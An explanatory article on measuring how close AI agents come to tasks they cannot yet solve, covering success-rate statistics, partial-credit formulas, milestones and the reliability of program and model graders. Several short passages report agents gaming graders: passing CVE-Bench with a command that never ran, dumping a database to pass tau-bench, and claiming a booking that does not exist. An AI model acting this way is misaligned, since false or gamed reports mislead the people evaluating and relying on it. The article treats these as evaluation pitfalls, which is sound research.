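# Partial credit, milestones and hints as measures of progress on tasks AI systems cannot yet solve

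## Why pass/fail scores say little about unsolved tasks

Partial credit, milestones and hints are ways to measure how close an AI system comes to finishing a task it cannot yet finish. The usual test scores each attempt only as a pass or a fail, so a system that cannot yet do the task gets nothing but fails, however close it comes. AI developers and governments have set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, including the ability to break into computer networks, at which they say new precautions are needed. If a system's score stays at zero until it first succeeds, they have no time to prepare.

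### Agents, tasks and runs

Most of the systems tested are agents, which are language models run in a loop with tools. The model writes a command or clicks a button, software carries out the action and returns the result, and the model uses that result to choose its next action. According to Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the model and the surrounding software together. The same model can get a different score when that software is improved.

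A task is a starting situation, a goal, and a way of checking whether the agent reached the goal. Suppose an office worker asks an agent to book a flight to a meeting. The agent has to

1. find the date and place of the meeting in the calendar,
2. choose a flight that arrives in time and fits the budget,
3. enter the traveller's details,
4. pay with the company card,
5. put the booking into the calendar.

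A run is one attempt at this, from the untouched calendar until the agent stops or uses up its budget. The budget is usually a token budget, which limits how much text the model may read and write. Afterwards a program or a person checks the result. Anthropic's guide, which also uses flight booking as an example, notes that an agent may end by saying it has booked a flight when the airline's database has no reservation. The check therefore depends on whether the reservation exists, regardless of what the agent says.

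Language models don't behave the same way every time, so an agent given the same instructions can book a flight on Monday and fail on Tuesday. Evaluators therefore want to know the end-to-end success rate, which is the share of unaided runs from the beginning that finish the whole task. If the agent books the flight in seven of ten runs, its estimated success rate is 70%.

### What ten failures rule out

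Now suppose that all ten runs fail. Ten is a realistic number: the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, ran each task ten times per model for most results in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Ten failures are far from enough to show that the agent cannot book flights.

If the true success rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the record excludes those rates that would have produced it less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest rate still standing:

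p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 in the shortcut 3/n comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits its formal statement to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots, gives the exact limits for robots that never failed as 13.9% after 20 trials and 5.8% after 50, and the same arithmetic applies to agents that never succeeded. For ten runs, the exact limit is 25.9%, while the shortcut gives 30%. Ten failures therefore do not exclude a success rate of one in four, since an agent with that rate would still fail all ten runs in between 5% and 6% of such tests.

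An agent that scored zero may still have a one in four chance of making a booking on each attempt. Someone who made ten independent attempts with it would have a 94% chance of getting at least one booking. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) point out in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* that a record of failures is evidence about single attempts, while the risk from a deployed system depends on how many attempts it gets.

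Adding more runs helps, but slowly. Kaur calculates that ruling out a success rate of 1% takes 299 trials without a success. Waiting for a success also takes many runs when the success rate, p, is low. The average number needed is 1/p, or a thousand runs for an agent that succeeds once in a thousand. For this reason, Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, consider plain repetition impractical for many long tasks.

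Kaur also asks how much a clean record should change anyone's opinion. In one example, a tester trying to learn whether a model's true rate of harmful answers is 0.1% or 0.05% sends it 520 prompts meant to provoke them and gets none. This result is 0.77 times as likely under the higher rate as under the lower one, and a ratio of 1 would be no evidence either way. A clean record is strong evidence against a high rate, because a harmful answer would probably have appeared by then. Similarly, zero successes are strong evidence that an agent isn't reliable, but they don't help much in telling whether it can't do the task at all or just succeeds rarely, which is usually the more interesting question for an unsolved task.

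The test may also be at fault. Anthropic says that when a leading model fails all 100 attempts at a task, the task is most likely broken, and it advises evaluators to check the instructions and grading first. The company describes a booking test in which its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that got the customer a better result, but the grader marked the run as a failure.

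### How gradual improvement produces sudden success

Small chances of error compound over a long task. If the booking agent must get all five steps right, and has the same independent probability of getting each one right, its success rate on the whole task is that probability raised to the fifth power.

| Success rate on each step | Success rate on the whole task | Chance that ten runs all fail |
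|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.2% | 98% |
| 50% | 3% | 73% |
| 70% | 17% | 16% |
| 90% | 59% | 0.01% |

An agent whose success rate on each step rises from 30% to 50% has become much better at office work, but ten runs before the improvement and ten runs after it would most likely both score zero. Two more improvements of the same size, to 90% on each step, raise the score from about zero to about six in ten, which would look like a breakthrough to someone who counted only finished bookings.

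The effect is stronger on longer tasks. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the formula to find how many steps a model can complete before its chance of a flawless run drops to one half. This number is ln(0.5)/ln(p), where p is the accuracy per step. It is about 34 steps at 98% accuracy and about 69 at 99%. A gain of one percentage point, which would hardly show on a test of single steps, roughly doubles the length of task the model can complete without error half the time.

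Real agents do not follow the formula closely. Sinha and colleagues tested this with an exercise designed to need no planning or outside knowledge, in which models looked up numbers in a list and kept a running total. Qwen3-32B, an open model from 2025, was nearly perfect on the first step, but within 15 turns its total had gone wrong in more than half of its runs. Accuracy fell as the exercise went on, partly because models made more mistakes when they could see their earlier ones. Models that reasoned at length before answering did not have this problem. Agents can also notice and fix their errors, which the formula does not account for, and this makes long tasks easier than it predicts. The table is therefore a better guide to the general pattern than to exact values.

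A similar argument arose in research on language models. In the early 2020s, researchers reported "emergent abilities", skills that seemed absent from smaller models and then appeared abruptly in larger ones. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that many of these jumps came from all-or-nothing metrics, such as marking a sum correct only if every digit was right, and from test sets too small to detect the rare successes of small models. When they rescored the same answers from the GPT-3 family by the number of wrong tokens (the chunks of text a model writes), performance on arithmetic improved smoothly with model size.

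Later work has shown that that reply does not hold in general. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, review several studies in which gains remain abrupt under continuous metrics. In one study, models trained in the same way from different random starting points either acquired the skill or did not, and the share that acquired it rose smoothly with model size. Berti and colleagues also object to the rescoring itself, because a model that answers 2724 when the sum is 9724 has only one token wrong but is off by 7,000. Both objections also apply to agents. A graded score may reveal progress that pass/fail scoring hides, but some abilities may appear abruptly on any scale, and partial credit can reward answers that are not close to correct in any useful sense.

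### Changing the score, the start or the help

To get a result other than zero from an unsolved task, an evaluator has to alter something about the ordinary run.

The least intrusive change is to the scoring. The agent still works alone from the beginning, but the evaluator gives partial credit by awarding points for the parts it completed. This requires milestones, which are intermediate states that someone can check, such as a suitable flight in the basket or a payment that went through. Tests use different formulas to combine the points into a progress score between 0 and 1. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a collection of long computer tasks, has about 27 milestones per task. It uses them because pass/fail scoring gave the same mark to an agent that got nowhere and an agent that missed only a final verification step. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, 2026) used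 milestones because no agent completed any of its ten hacking exercises in preliminary testing. Each exercise ends when the agent takes full control of a machine and retrieves a hidden piece of text. With milestones, the best model in the full comparison scored 35%, and differences between the models became visible.

Partial credit measures how far an agent gets unaided, but not whether it could complete the steps after its failure. If a booking agent always picks a flight that lands after the user's meeting, the evaluator never learns whether it could have taken a correct booking through to payment.

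Evaluators can deal with this by using a prepared start, in which they complete the earlier milestones and the agent takes over from there. For example, the right flight is already in the basket and the traveller's details are filled in. This tests whether the agent can do the next part of the task when everything before it has gone well. By testing every milestone this way, evaluators can find the one that stops the agent. They can also multiply the separate success rates to estimate the success rate for the whole task. However, they must assume that the tidy situation they prepare resembles the one an agent would have reached by itself.

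The remaining option is to help the agent during the run. An evaluator can write hints in advance and give them in fixed amounts, called assistance levels, from none up to most of the solution. Or an expert can steer. In the procedure that Højmark and colleagues examined, the model proposes several possible next actions and the expert takes the first that seems to make progress. These methods measure how much the agent lacks. Of two agents that score zero unaided on booking a flight, one may succeed once it learns that the search form requires a three-letter airport code, while the other needs an expert to choose every click.

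### Ranking, estimating and forecasting

Evaluators put graded scores to different uses, and a score that serves one of them well can be useless for another.

Ranking models is the least demanding use of scores, since only the order has to be right, but pass/fail results can require many trials even for that. Telling a success rate of 60% from one of 70% takes about 356 independent trials for each system, according to *Physical AI*. When success rates are near zero, pass/fail results may not separate the systems at all. On 140 tasks in *MacAgentBench* (2026), a test of agents on Apple desktop computers, two models from the same family each passed 1.4% of the time, but the larger model got more done, with a checkpoint score of 12.9% compared with 8.9%. Checkpoint scores can overstate progress, however, because some checkpoints in that test only verify that the agent left existing files undamaged,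 and a system that passed no tasks still collected a few points for them.

A progress score does not measure the chance of success. For example, one booking agent might complete the first three of five steps in every run and always fail at payment, while another books the flight perfectly in one run out of five and otherwise achieves nothing. With equal points per step, the first agent has a progress score of 0.6 and the second 0.2, but the first has no chance of finishing a booking and the second has a 20% chance. Prepared starts and expert choices can yield probabilities. Højmark and colleagues checked such probabilities against agents' real success rates and found that the estimates were often too low.

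Forecasting the first solution is even harder, because it concerns models that do not exist yet. The agent that always fails at payment might need one small fix and succeed in its next version, or it might stay stuck there for years, and a score of 0.6 is compatible with both. Learning which is typical requires the graded scores of successive models on the same task and the date when a model first finished it unaided. The time between a clear rise in the graded score and that first solution is the lead time, which is how much warning the score would have given. A short record of scores is a poor guide to lead time. In May 2026, AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that a model had completed a previously unsolved simulated cyberattack in three of ten attempts. AISI also stated in that post that its evidence could not show when AI would reach any particular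 capability threshold.

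## Turning completed steps into a score

A progress score depends on what the agent did and on choices the evaluator made before the run began, so two evaluators could grade the same run and report 25% and 60% without either making a mistake.

Suppose an evaluator splits the flight booking into four ordered checkpoints containing ten pass/fail checks in all. A checkpoint is a milestone together with the checks that test it.

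| Checkpoint | Checks | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Find the meeting | date, place | 2 of 2 |
| Choose a flight | arrives in time, fits the budget | 1 of 2 |
| Enter the traveller's details | name, date of birth, passport number, email | 3 of 4 |
| Pay | charge on the company card, reservation in the airline's database | 0 of 2 |

The agent read the calendar correctly, picked a flight that arrives in time but costs too much, mistyped the passport number and stopped before paying.

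### Splitting the task

The easiest way to find checkpoints is to take them from a known solution. Al-Kaswan and colleagues took theirs from published walkthroughs of the hacking exercises. Each exercise has a single solution path, and a run's score is the number of checkpoints it passes.

There is rarely only one way to do office work, so evaluators often score parts of the finished product instead of the steps taken. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (Gill, Ishmam and colleagues, 2026) presents KNOWS, a set of 110 tasks in which an agent searches the web and turns what it finds into a document, spreadsheet or slide deck. One task is to make a school presentation on the history of video games. The title slide is a checkpoint with six checks, including ones for the presenter's name and the dark-orange lettering of the topic. The content slides have eight checks, the summary slide four and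 the images four. Each task and its grading program took 9 to 18 hours of expert work to build.

Splitting a task into steps seems worth the effort. *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (2026) cites a finding from Odysseys, a test on long web tasks, that graded checkpoints agreed with human opinion better than a single overall judgment of the run did.

KNOWS has four ways to combine the checks. Let C be the number of checkpoints in a task, Sⱼ the number of checks in checkpoint j, and kⱼ the number of those checks the agent passed.

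| Score | Formula for one task | Booking run |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 1 if kⱼ = Sⱼ for every checkpoint, otherwise 0 | 0% |
| Average successful checkpoints | (number of checkpoints with kⱼ = Sⱼ) / C | 1/4 = 25% |
| Average checkpoint fraction | (1/C) × Σ kⱼ/Sⱼ | (1 + 0.5 + 0.75 + 0)/4 = 56% |
| Step fraction | Σ kⱼ / Σ Sⱼ | 6/10 = 60% |

The success rate gives credit only for a finished booking. Counting whole checkpoints gives credit only for finished milestones, so the nearly complete form scores the same as an empty one. The average checkpoint fraction gives credit for partly finished checkpoints and weights all four equally. The step fraction weights all ten checks equally, so the form counts for 40% of the task just because it has four fields.

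That last property makes the step fraction depend on how finely the evaluator splits the work. If the evaluator tested each field on the form with two checks instead of one, and the agent passed six of the eight, the step fraction would rise from 60% to 64% even though the agent had done nothing differently. The other three scores would not change.

Gill and colleagues list the step fraction as the loosest of the four scores. It is the highest in the booking run, but not in their own results, where all seven systems had a lower step fraction than average checkpoint fraction. This happens when agents do worse on the checkpoints that contain more checks. The best system, Perplexity's Comet browser running Claude Opus 4.7, had an average checkpoint fraction of 70.0% and a step fraction of 64.7%. It completed 35.4% of checkpoints and had a success rate of 2.7%. One of its slide decks was too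 jumbled to use but still got 54% and 59% on the two looser scores, compared with 14% on whole checkpoints.

*Benchmarking Agent Memory in Interdependent Multi-Session Agentic Tasks* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two formulas in MemoryArena, a test of whether agents can use what they learnt in earlier sessions, with subtasks in place of checkpoints and constraints in place of checks. The hard progress score is the share of subtasks that the agent passed outright, and corresponds to the average successful checkpoints. The soft progress score is the average share of constraints that the agent satisfied in each subtask, and corresponds to the average checkpoint fraction.

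MemoryArena's group travel tasks show why a softer score can be useful. The agent starts with one traveller's fixed itinerary, then five to eight more people join one at a time. A newcomer may want to have dinner with an earlier traveller on the second day, or to stay in a better hotel than that traveller's. Each newcomer needs a plan with 30 slots, and breaking one constraint fails the whole subtask. No agent completed any of the 270 tasks, and hard progress scores ranged from 0% to 6%, while soft scores ranged from 0% to 62%.

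Which model ranks higher also depends on the score. Gemini 3 Flash had a soft score of 62% and a hard score of 1%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 44% and 6%. Gemini satisfied more of the constraints overall, but Claude more often got a traveller's entire plan right. Someone who has to repair the plans by hand might therefore prefer Gemini, while someone who can only use finished plans would prefer Claude.

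### Deciding whether order matters

None of these formulas accounts for the order of the steps, so the booking agent earns credit for typing the traveller's name into a form for a flight that the company will not pay for.

A stricter rule comes from γ-Scape, a benchmark in which agents control a simulated robot that fetches, stores and rearranges objects in furnished rooms. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *γ-Scape*, give no credit for an operation until all of its prerequisites have earned theirs. Let cᵢ[k] be 1 if operation i has earned credit by the k-th measurement and 0 if it has not, and let eᵢ[k] be the result of the operation's own test at that moment. Then

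cᵢ[k] = cᵢ[k−1] OR (eᵢ[k] AND cⱼ[k−1] = 1 for every prerequisite j)

Every operation starts with zero credit. Because the rule uses the prerequisites' credit from the previous measurement, a single observation cannot prove several successive operations. The operations don't all have to follow a fixed order. A robot that has to collect objects from two rooms can start in either, since neither pickup is a prerequisite of the other.

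If each booking checkpoint counts as one operation and requires the one before it, the run scores 25%, the same as the share of whole checkpoints completed. If the agent had filled in the form perfectly, the share of whole checkpoints would rise to 50%, but the ordered score would stay at 25% because the over-budget flight fails an earlier checkpoint.

*Mind2Web 2* (2025), a set of 130 long web searches, uses a similar rule. Its evaluators can mark part of a task as sequential, so that nothing after a failed step is scored. The paper's example is a request to find a certain paper and then its first author's email address. If the agent found the wrong paper, there is no point in grading the address. Applied to the booking run, with any missed check counting as a failure, this rule keeps the full credit for the meeting and the half credit for the flight but drops the rest, which lowers the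 average checkpoint fraction from 56% to 38%.

Withholding credit for a later step because an earlier one failed is fair only if the later step means nothing without the earlier one. If an agent finds the wrong paper, the email address it takes from that paper is worthless. But if it chooses a ticket that is too expensive and then enters the correct date of birth, the second step still shows that it can fill in forms, and an evaluator who doesn't count it loses that information. A step's prerequisites should therefore include only what it really needs, which is often less than all the steps listed before it.

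Fixed steps cause another problem when an agent reaches the goal by a route the evaluator did not foresee. Zhang and colleagues judge success separately from step credit, using the final state of the room and any conditions the task sets along the way, so a robot can complete a task without earning credit for every operation on the reference route.

In MemoryArena's web search tasks, an agent's progress score can be much lower than its success rate. The agent answers a series of questions, each adding a condition to the search, and solves the task if its last answer is right. An agent that looked up its old notes by keyword solved 28% of these tasks, but its average progress score was 9%. An agent that remembers the earlier conditions can find the final answer even if its earlier answers were wrong, so the intermediate questions are not necessary steps. On such a task, a low progress score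 is poor evidence that the agent is far from success.

One fix is to infer earlier steps from a correct final product. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025) has a task in which an agent adds up a client's assets and debts. The agent earns one point for reading the right files, one for calculating the totals, and two for writing the result to a file in the required format. For tasks that depend on a final product, the grading program also awards "make-good" credit. If the product is correct, the agent gets the points for reading the inputs even when the log doesn't show that it read them.

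### Weighting the items

In that example the final file is worth twice as much as either step before it. Every scoring rule has such weights, even those that appear to have none. The average checkpoint fraction gives each checkpoint the same weight, and the step fraction weights each checkpoint by its number of checks.

The general formula, in the form that Zhang and colleagues use, is

progress = Σ wᵢcᵢ / Σ wᵢ

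where wᵢ is the weight of item i and cᵢ is 1 if the agent has earned credit for it. Their weights depend on the kind of operation. Picking up an object and putting it down each have a base weight of 1.00, opening or closing a door or drawer has 1.20, moving to another place has 1.35, and passing an object from one hand to the other has 1.60. Complications add to this. Moving while carrying something gets an extra 0.25, for instance, for a total of 1.60. The weights are the same for every system and fixed before any run.

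For the booking, an evaluator might care most about the payment and a good deal about the flight, and give the checkpoints weights of 1, 3, 1 and 5. With partial credit inside each checkpoint, the score is

(1 × 1 + 3 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.75 + 5 × 0) / 10 = 32.5%

compared with 56% under equal weights. These weights express importance to the company. Weights for difficulty could look quite different, since typing in a card number is easier than comparing flights. A score built on importance is a reasonable measure of how much of the valuable work is done. It shouldn't be read as a measure of how much of the difficulty is behind the agent, and for an unsolved task that is often what people want to know.

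### Items that can veto the rest

Some requirements are so important that giving them a large weight in the score is not enough. A shopping list that exceeds the customer's budget is no good, however well the agent chose each item.

*Mind2Web 2* handles this with a rubric tree. The whole task is at the top and branches into requirements, which branch again until each end point, or leaf, is a simple pass/fail question. The trees have 50 nodes on average and the largest has 603. Evaluators mark each node as critical or non-critical, and scores travel upwards by a rule that the paper calls gate-then-average:

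- if any critical child of a node scores less than 1, the node scores 0
- if all critical children score 1, the node's score is the average of its non-critical children
- if there are no non-critical children and every critical child scores 1, the node scores 1

In one task the agent has to find five pieces of furniture within a total budget. The budget is critical, so exceeding it reduces the score for the whole task to zero. The pieces are non-critical, so finding three correct ones within budget earns 60%. The conditions on each piece are all critical, so a wardrobe that meets most but not all of them earns nothing.

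This rule can wipe out a lot of real work. Gandhi, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026), in *PPT-EVAL*, adapted it for 120 tasks in PowerPoint and found that it often gave nothing for partial progress. In one task the agent had to add a processor to a diagram. It drew the new circle, but put it in the wrong place and did not update a related chart. Gate-then-average scores that attempt at zero. Their replacement, for a node with both kinds of children, is

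score = max(0, A − 0.3 × (1 − B))

where A is the average score of the critical children and B the average of the non-critical ones. Critical items now earn proportional credit, and failures on secondary items, such as untidy formatting or changes nobody requested, can cost at most 0.3. If all the children are of the same kind, the score is their plain average.

The flight checkpoint, where the agent met the arrival time and missed the budget, comes out like this under the two rules:

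| Which check is critical | Mind2Web 2 | PPT-Eval |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0 | 0.5 |
| Only arriving in time | 0 | 0.7 |
| Only fitting the budget | 0 | 0 |
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |

In the second row, the agent passed the only critical check but still gets zero from gate-then-average, because that rule uses critical items only to open the gate and leaves them out of the average. The difference is larger for the task as a whole. Nobody can fly without a flight, correct details and a payment, so an evaluator could well mark all four checkpoints as critical. If the checkpoints keep the fractions they earned (1, 0.5, 0.75 and 0), the Mind2Web 2 rule then gives 0 and the PPT-Eval rule gives 56%.

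To test their rubrics, Gandhi and colleagues had people produce two to four attempts at each of 30 tasks, aiming at no progress, some progress, significant progress or perfect completion. The scores ranked the attempts much as the people had intended, with a Kendall correlation of 0.77, where 1 means perfect agreement about order. All the attempts meant to show no progress and 89% of those meant to be perfect scored in the intended range, but only 44% of those meant to show some progress and 62% of those meant to show significant progress did. Many of the misses fell on the wrong side of 0.5, so such a score is more reliable for ranking two attempts than for claiming that an agent is "more than halfway". The test covered the rubrics and the formula together, so it can't show how much of the agreement came from the new formula.

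### Whether later failure cancels earlier credit

An agent can also undo its own work. Suppose the booking agent reloads the page before giving up, and the form loses the three details it had entered correctly. An evaluator who grades the final state counts three of ten checks passed, or 30%, while one who grades the best point of the run still counts six, or 60%.

PPT-Eval grades only the final result, by comparing the original file with the one the agent leaves behind. γ-Scape also requires the right final state for success, but progress credit is permanent. A robot that puts a mug on a shelf and later knocks it off fails the task but keeps the progress credit. The best system on γ-Scape completed 21.8% of the tasks and averaged 39.1% progress. Both figures come from the best of three attempts at each task, so a single attempt would on average do no better and probably worse.

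Some tasks have no finishing line at all. Pan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The World Won't Wait*, test agents on six types of video game that keep running while the model decides what to do. They score the furthest point of each game:

score = 100 × min(p/R, 1)

Here p is peak progress, which later failure does not reduce. R is a target for that type of game, such as 3,200 pixels in Mario, 85 pieces of food in Snake or 260 lines in Tetris. A run in which Mario covers 1,600 pixels and then hits an enemy scores 50. GPT-6.1-sol, which took about 19 seconds per response, averaged 1.51, and a much faster model called Jev averaged 13.51.

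Such a score is somewhat suspect when quoted alone, because it depends on the targets. Doubling R would halve every score below the cap, and equal scores in Snake and Tetris do not mean equal skill. Comparing two models on the same games avoids this problem, since both face the same targets.

For tasks with real consequences, it makes sense to check different kinds of achievement separately. *VibeLifeBench* (2026), a test of personal assistants over long periods, checks the actions required at certain stages, the limits that must hold throughout, and the final state. Each check has a weight, and the score is the share of the total weight that the agent earns. An assistant that sends a reminder on time but later overspends keeps the credit for the reminder and loses the credit for staying within budget.

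Peak progress better measures how far an agent can get on an unsolved task, because an agent that reached the payment page once has shown that it can. The final state better reflects what a user would receive.

### Extra credit for finishing

All the partial scores so far treat the last check like any other item of the same weight. *TheAgentCompany* (2024), a test of agents on workplace tasks, reserves half of the credit for completing everything:

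score = 0.5 × (points earned / points available) + 0.5 × (1 if the task is complete, otherwise 0)

With one point per check, the booking run earns 0.5 × 0.6 + 0 = 30%. An agent that missed only one of the ten checks would get 45%, and one that missed none would get 100%. The rule rewards partial work but keeps a strong incentive to finish, and no unfinished task can reach 50%.

The bonus makes the average score hard to interpret. The average equals half the average share of points plus half the success rate, so an agent that collects 60% of the points on every task and finishes none gets the same 30% as one that finishes 30% of the tasks and earns no points on the others. Publishing the success rate alongside the score distinguishes the two. On tasks that no agent has completed, the bonus does nothing useful, because every score is half what it would be without it.

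### PaperBench: a tree with 8,316 items

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), the largest worked-out example of these choices, tests whether agents can repeat published AI research. It uses 20 papers from a leading 2024 machine learning conference. The agent gets a paper and has to write the code for its experiments from scratch, without looking at the original code. Each paper has a rubric tree, hidden from the agent, that lists what a full replication requires. The 20 trees have 8,316 leaves in total.

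Starace and colleagues wrote each rubric with one of the paper's authors over several weeks. They kept splitting requirements until an expert who knew the paper could check any of the smallest ones, called leaves, in under 15 minutes. Each leaf is graded pass or fail, and each parent's score is the weighted average of its children's scores, up to a single replication score. A leaf's share of that score is therefore its share of the weight in its group, multiplied by the share of each group above it. For example, a leaf with a quarter of the weight in a group that has a third of the weight in the whole paper is worth one twelfth of the paper's score. The weights reflect importance, not necessarily difficulty.

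There are no critical items and no bonus for finishing. Partial credit comes from three kinds of leaf. An agent earns a "Code Development" leaf if its code appears to implement something correctly, an "Execution" leaf if the code ran, and a "Result Match" leaf if the output supports the paper's finding. The first two kinds let the score rise gradually before the agent can match the results, which is hard to do. In principle the "Result Match" leaves would be enough on their own, because replication means matching the results. To grade execution and results, the evaluators copy the agent's code to a fresh machine and run it there, which makes it harder to pass off invented numbers as results.

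The score depends heavily on which leaves are counted. A cheaper version, PaperBench Code-Dev, keeps only the leaves about code and skips running it. The OpenAI model o1 scored 43.4% on this version and 24.4% on the full test, using the same agent software. Its scores on the two had a correlation of only 0.48, so the cheaper version is a poor substitute for the full one because writing plausible code was a weak guide to completing the whole replication.

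The original scores, from early 2025, are out of date. Claude 3.5 Sonnet led the main comparison with 21.0%, followed by o1 with 13.2%, and the other four models scored under 10%. Different agent software, which made the models work in small steps and kept them from stopping early, raised o1 to 24.4% and lowered Claude to 16.1%. On three of the papers, people with or studying for doctorates in machine learning scored 41.4% after 48 hours of work, counting the best of three attempts at each paper, while o1 scored 26.6%.

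More recent scores are hard to compare with these. LLM Stats' *PaperBench* leaderboard has a single entry, 63.5% for Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It is unclear whether that score is for the full test, like the 21.0% from 2025, or for Code-Dev, where o1 already scored 43.4%. OpenAI's December 2025 safety report on GPT-5.2-Codex included a smaller version, Paperbench-10, whose scores are not directly comparable either because it uses fewer papers.

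*PAPERBENCHX* (2026) extends the idea to other sciences and gives a clearer view of current models. GPT-6 Astra had an average partial score of 59% on 93 tasks. It fully reproduced 13 of them, where full reproduction means scoring above 90%, a looser standard than passing every check. It did better at modelling (73%) and running the experiments (69%) than at validating the results (53%). Average scores across models also varied widely by field, from 34% for research on radio-frequency filters and related surfaces to 84% for computational materials science.

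## Checking that a step was really completed

Every progress score starts from a list of passed and failed checks. For the booking agent, an evaluator has to find out whether it put the right flight in the basket and whether the payment went through. Evaluators commonly do this in five ways, all of which sometimes give wrong results.

| Method | How it would check the payment | What it can miss | Cost |
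|---|---|---|---|
| Program that inspects the environment | Looks up the reservation in the airline's database | Steps that leave no trace, and results the agent did not cause | Expert time to write each check, then very little per run |
| Search of the run's log | Looks for the payment command | Commands that had no effect | Low |
| Submitted answer | Asks the agent for the booking reference | How the agent got the answer | Low, if the task has an answer that is hard to guess |
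| Expert reader | Reads the whole run | Anything the log does not show | Often hours per run |
| Model judge | Gives the log or screenshots to a language model | Anything the log does not show, plus the judge's own errors | Often cents per run, after people have tested the judge |

### Programs, logs and submitted answers

Inspecting the environment is usually the best method when possible, because it doesn't rely on the agent's own account. *OSWorld 2.0* uses programs that do this for most of its score. Model judges decide 11.53% of the total score, for matters such as whether an email suits its context, and never more than half of the score for any one task. The benchmark's developers accept a judge's instructions only after testing them on correct results and on similar-looking wrong ones.

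These programs stop working when the environment changes. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) examined ten widely used tests of agents in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* and found that 13 of the 46 web browser tasks in the original OSWorld no longer worked because the websites had changed. This lowered one agent's measured success rate on the browser tasks by 28 percentage points. Using a frozen copy of each website prevents this.

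A command that appears in a log may never have run. CVE-Bench, a security test, treated a certain command in a database log as proof that an attack had worked. Agents could pass by including the command anywhere in a request, even if the database never executed it. Zhu and colleagues found that this overstated performance by 32.5 percentage points. Checking for the command's effect avoids this problem.

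If a grader requires submitted answers to match exactly, it can reject a correct answer in an unexpected format, so the instructions should specify the format. If it instead accepts any reply that contains the right answer, an agent can pass by listing every possibility. On a few tasks in τ-bench, a test of customer service agents, an agent could pass by printing the whole database.

Guessing is less of a problem when the answer is long and random. CAISI, the centre at the US standards agency NIST that evaluates AI models, reported in late 2025 that agents often tried to guess the hidden text in hacking exercises and never succeeded. But milestone questions tend to have simpler answers. If a question has four plausible answers, an agent that guesses at random gets a quarter of the credit on average.

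### How often expert readers and model judges are wrong

Many milestones are too varied for a program to check, so someone has to read the run. In *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had people label runs on 305 computer tasks with 2,814 subgoals. For each action, the annotators recorded which subgoal it was aimed at, whether that subgoal was feasible, and whether the action advanced or completed it. Labeling took 5 to 20 hours per task.

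A second person labelled the same runs independently. The usual measure of agreement between two such people is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa measures agreement after correcting for chance. The correction is necessary because a judge who always answers "fail" is right 90% of the time if an agent fails 90% of its checks. Such a judge has a kappa of 0, and perfect agreement has a kappa of 1. The annotators' kappa was 0.94 on whether an action completed a subgoal, 0.87 on whether it made progress and 0.85 on feasibility.

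The best model judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, gave the right final status for 94.1% of subgoals, almost as many as the second human (95.6%). It was much worse at recognising progress towards a subgoal, scoring 74.7 out of 100 against the human's 94.1, and at judging feasibility, scoring 61.9 against 91.6. Judging the whole set cost about $250, while a smaller model got 91.2% of the final statuses right for about $15. Model judges are therefore a reasonable substitute for people in checking whether a step is complete, but a poor one in judging whether the agent was getting closer.

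Judges' accuracy varies from test to test. *iPrefBench* (2026), which tests phone agents on users' personal preferences, reports that its judge agreed with people on 95.7% of rubric items (κ = 0.89). For the everyday tasks in *ShellBench* (2026), the figure was 89.9% (κ = 0.75). In *iOSWorld* (2026), another test of phone agents, one automated judge gave an average score of 0.83 to runs that people scored at 0.70. It wrongly passed 188 items, compared with 79 for a judge that assessed the whole run.

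For unsolved tasks, wrong passes do the most damage. The *ShellBench* judge passed 12 of 76 items that people had failed (16%) and failed 16 of 202 that people had passed (8%). If a is the true share of checks that an agent passed, f the rate of wrong passes and m the rate of wrong fails, then

measured score = a(1 − m) + (1 − a)f

With these error rates, an agent that really passed none of its checks would score 16%, one that passed 10% would score about 24%, and one that passed 90% would score 84%. The rates are only illustrative, since *ShellBench* did not draw its items at random, but any judge that makes both kinds of error will make weak agents look better than they are and strong ones look worse. An evaluator who has measured f and m on similar runs can correct the average by solving the equation for a.

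Long runs can also be passed wrongly because many small successes hide the one failure that matters, a problem Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) call "evidence dilution" in *OS-Themis*. Their judge first picks out the key milestones, then compares the screenshots from just before and after each one. When they removed the selection and checked every action, the share of approved runs that had really succeeded fell from 92.8% to 79.7%. When they approved only runs in which every milestone passed, they recognised just 5% of the successful runs. Agents often make a mistake on a step and still finish the task, so a failed milestone is weak evidence that the whole task failed.

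### DeepRed: checkpoints from published walkthroughs

DeepRed, a set of hacking exercises by Al-Kaswan and colleagues, shows how much work a usable model judge takes. The agent controls one virtual machine and has to break into another. The checkpoints are yes/no items taken from published walkthroughs, such as identifying a service on the target, recovering a password or gaining a first foothold. Each checkpoint describes a result, so an agent can pass it with different tools from those in the walkthrough. But a walkthrough may skip a step or leave out an alternative route, and then the checkpoints omit it too.

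The team first tested whether people could apply the checkpoints consistently. Three models attempted each of the ten exercises twice, and two of four raters labelled each of the 60 runs. The first runs took several hours each to label, and later ones took less than an hour. Agreement between raters averaged a kappa of 0.78, and Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement across the whole panel, was 0.82.

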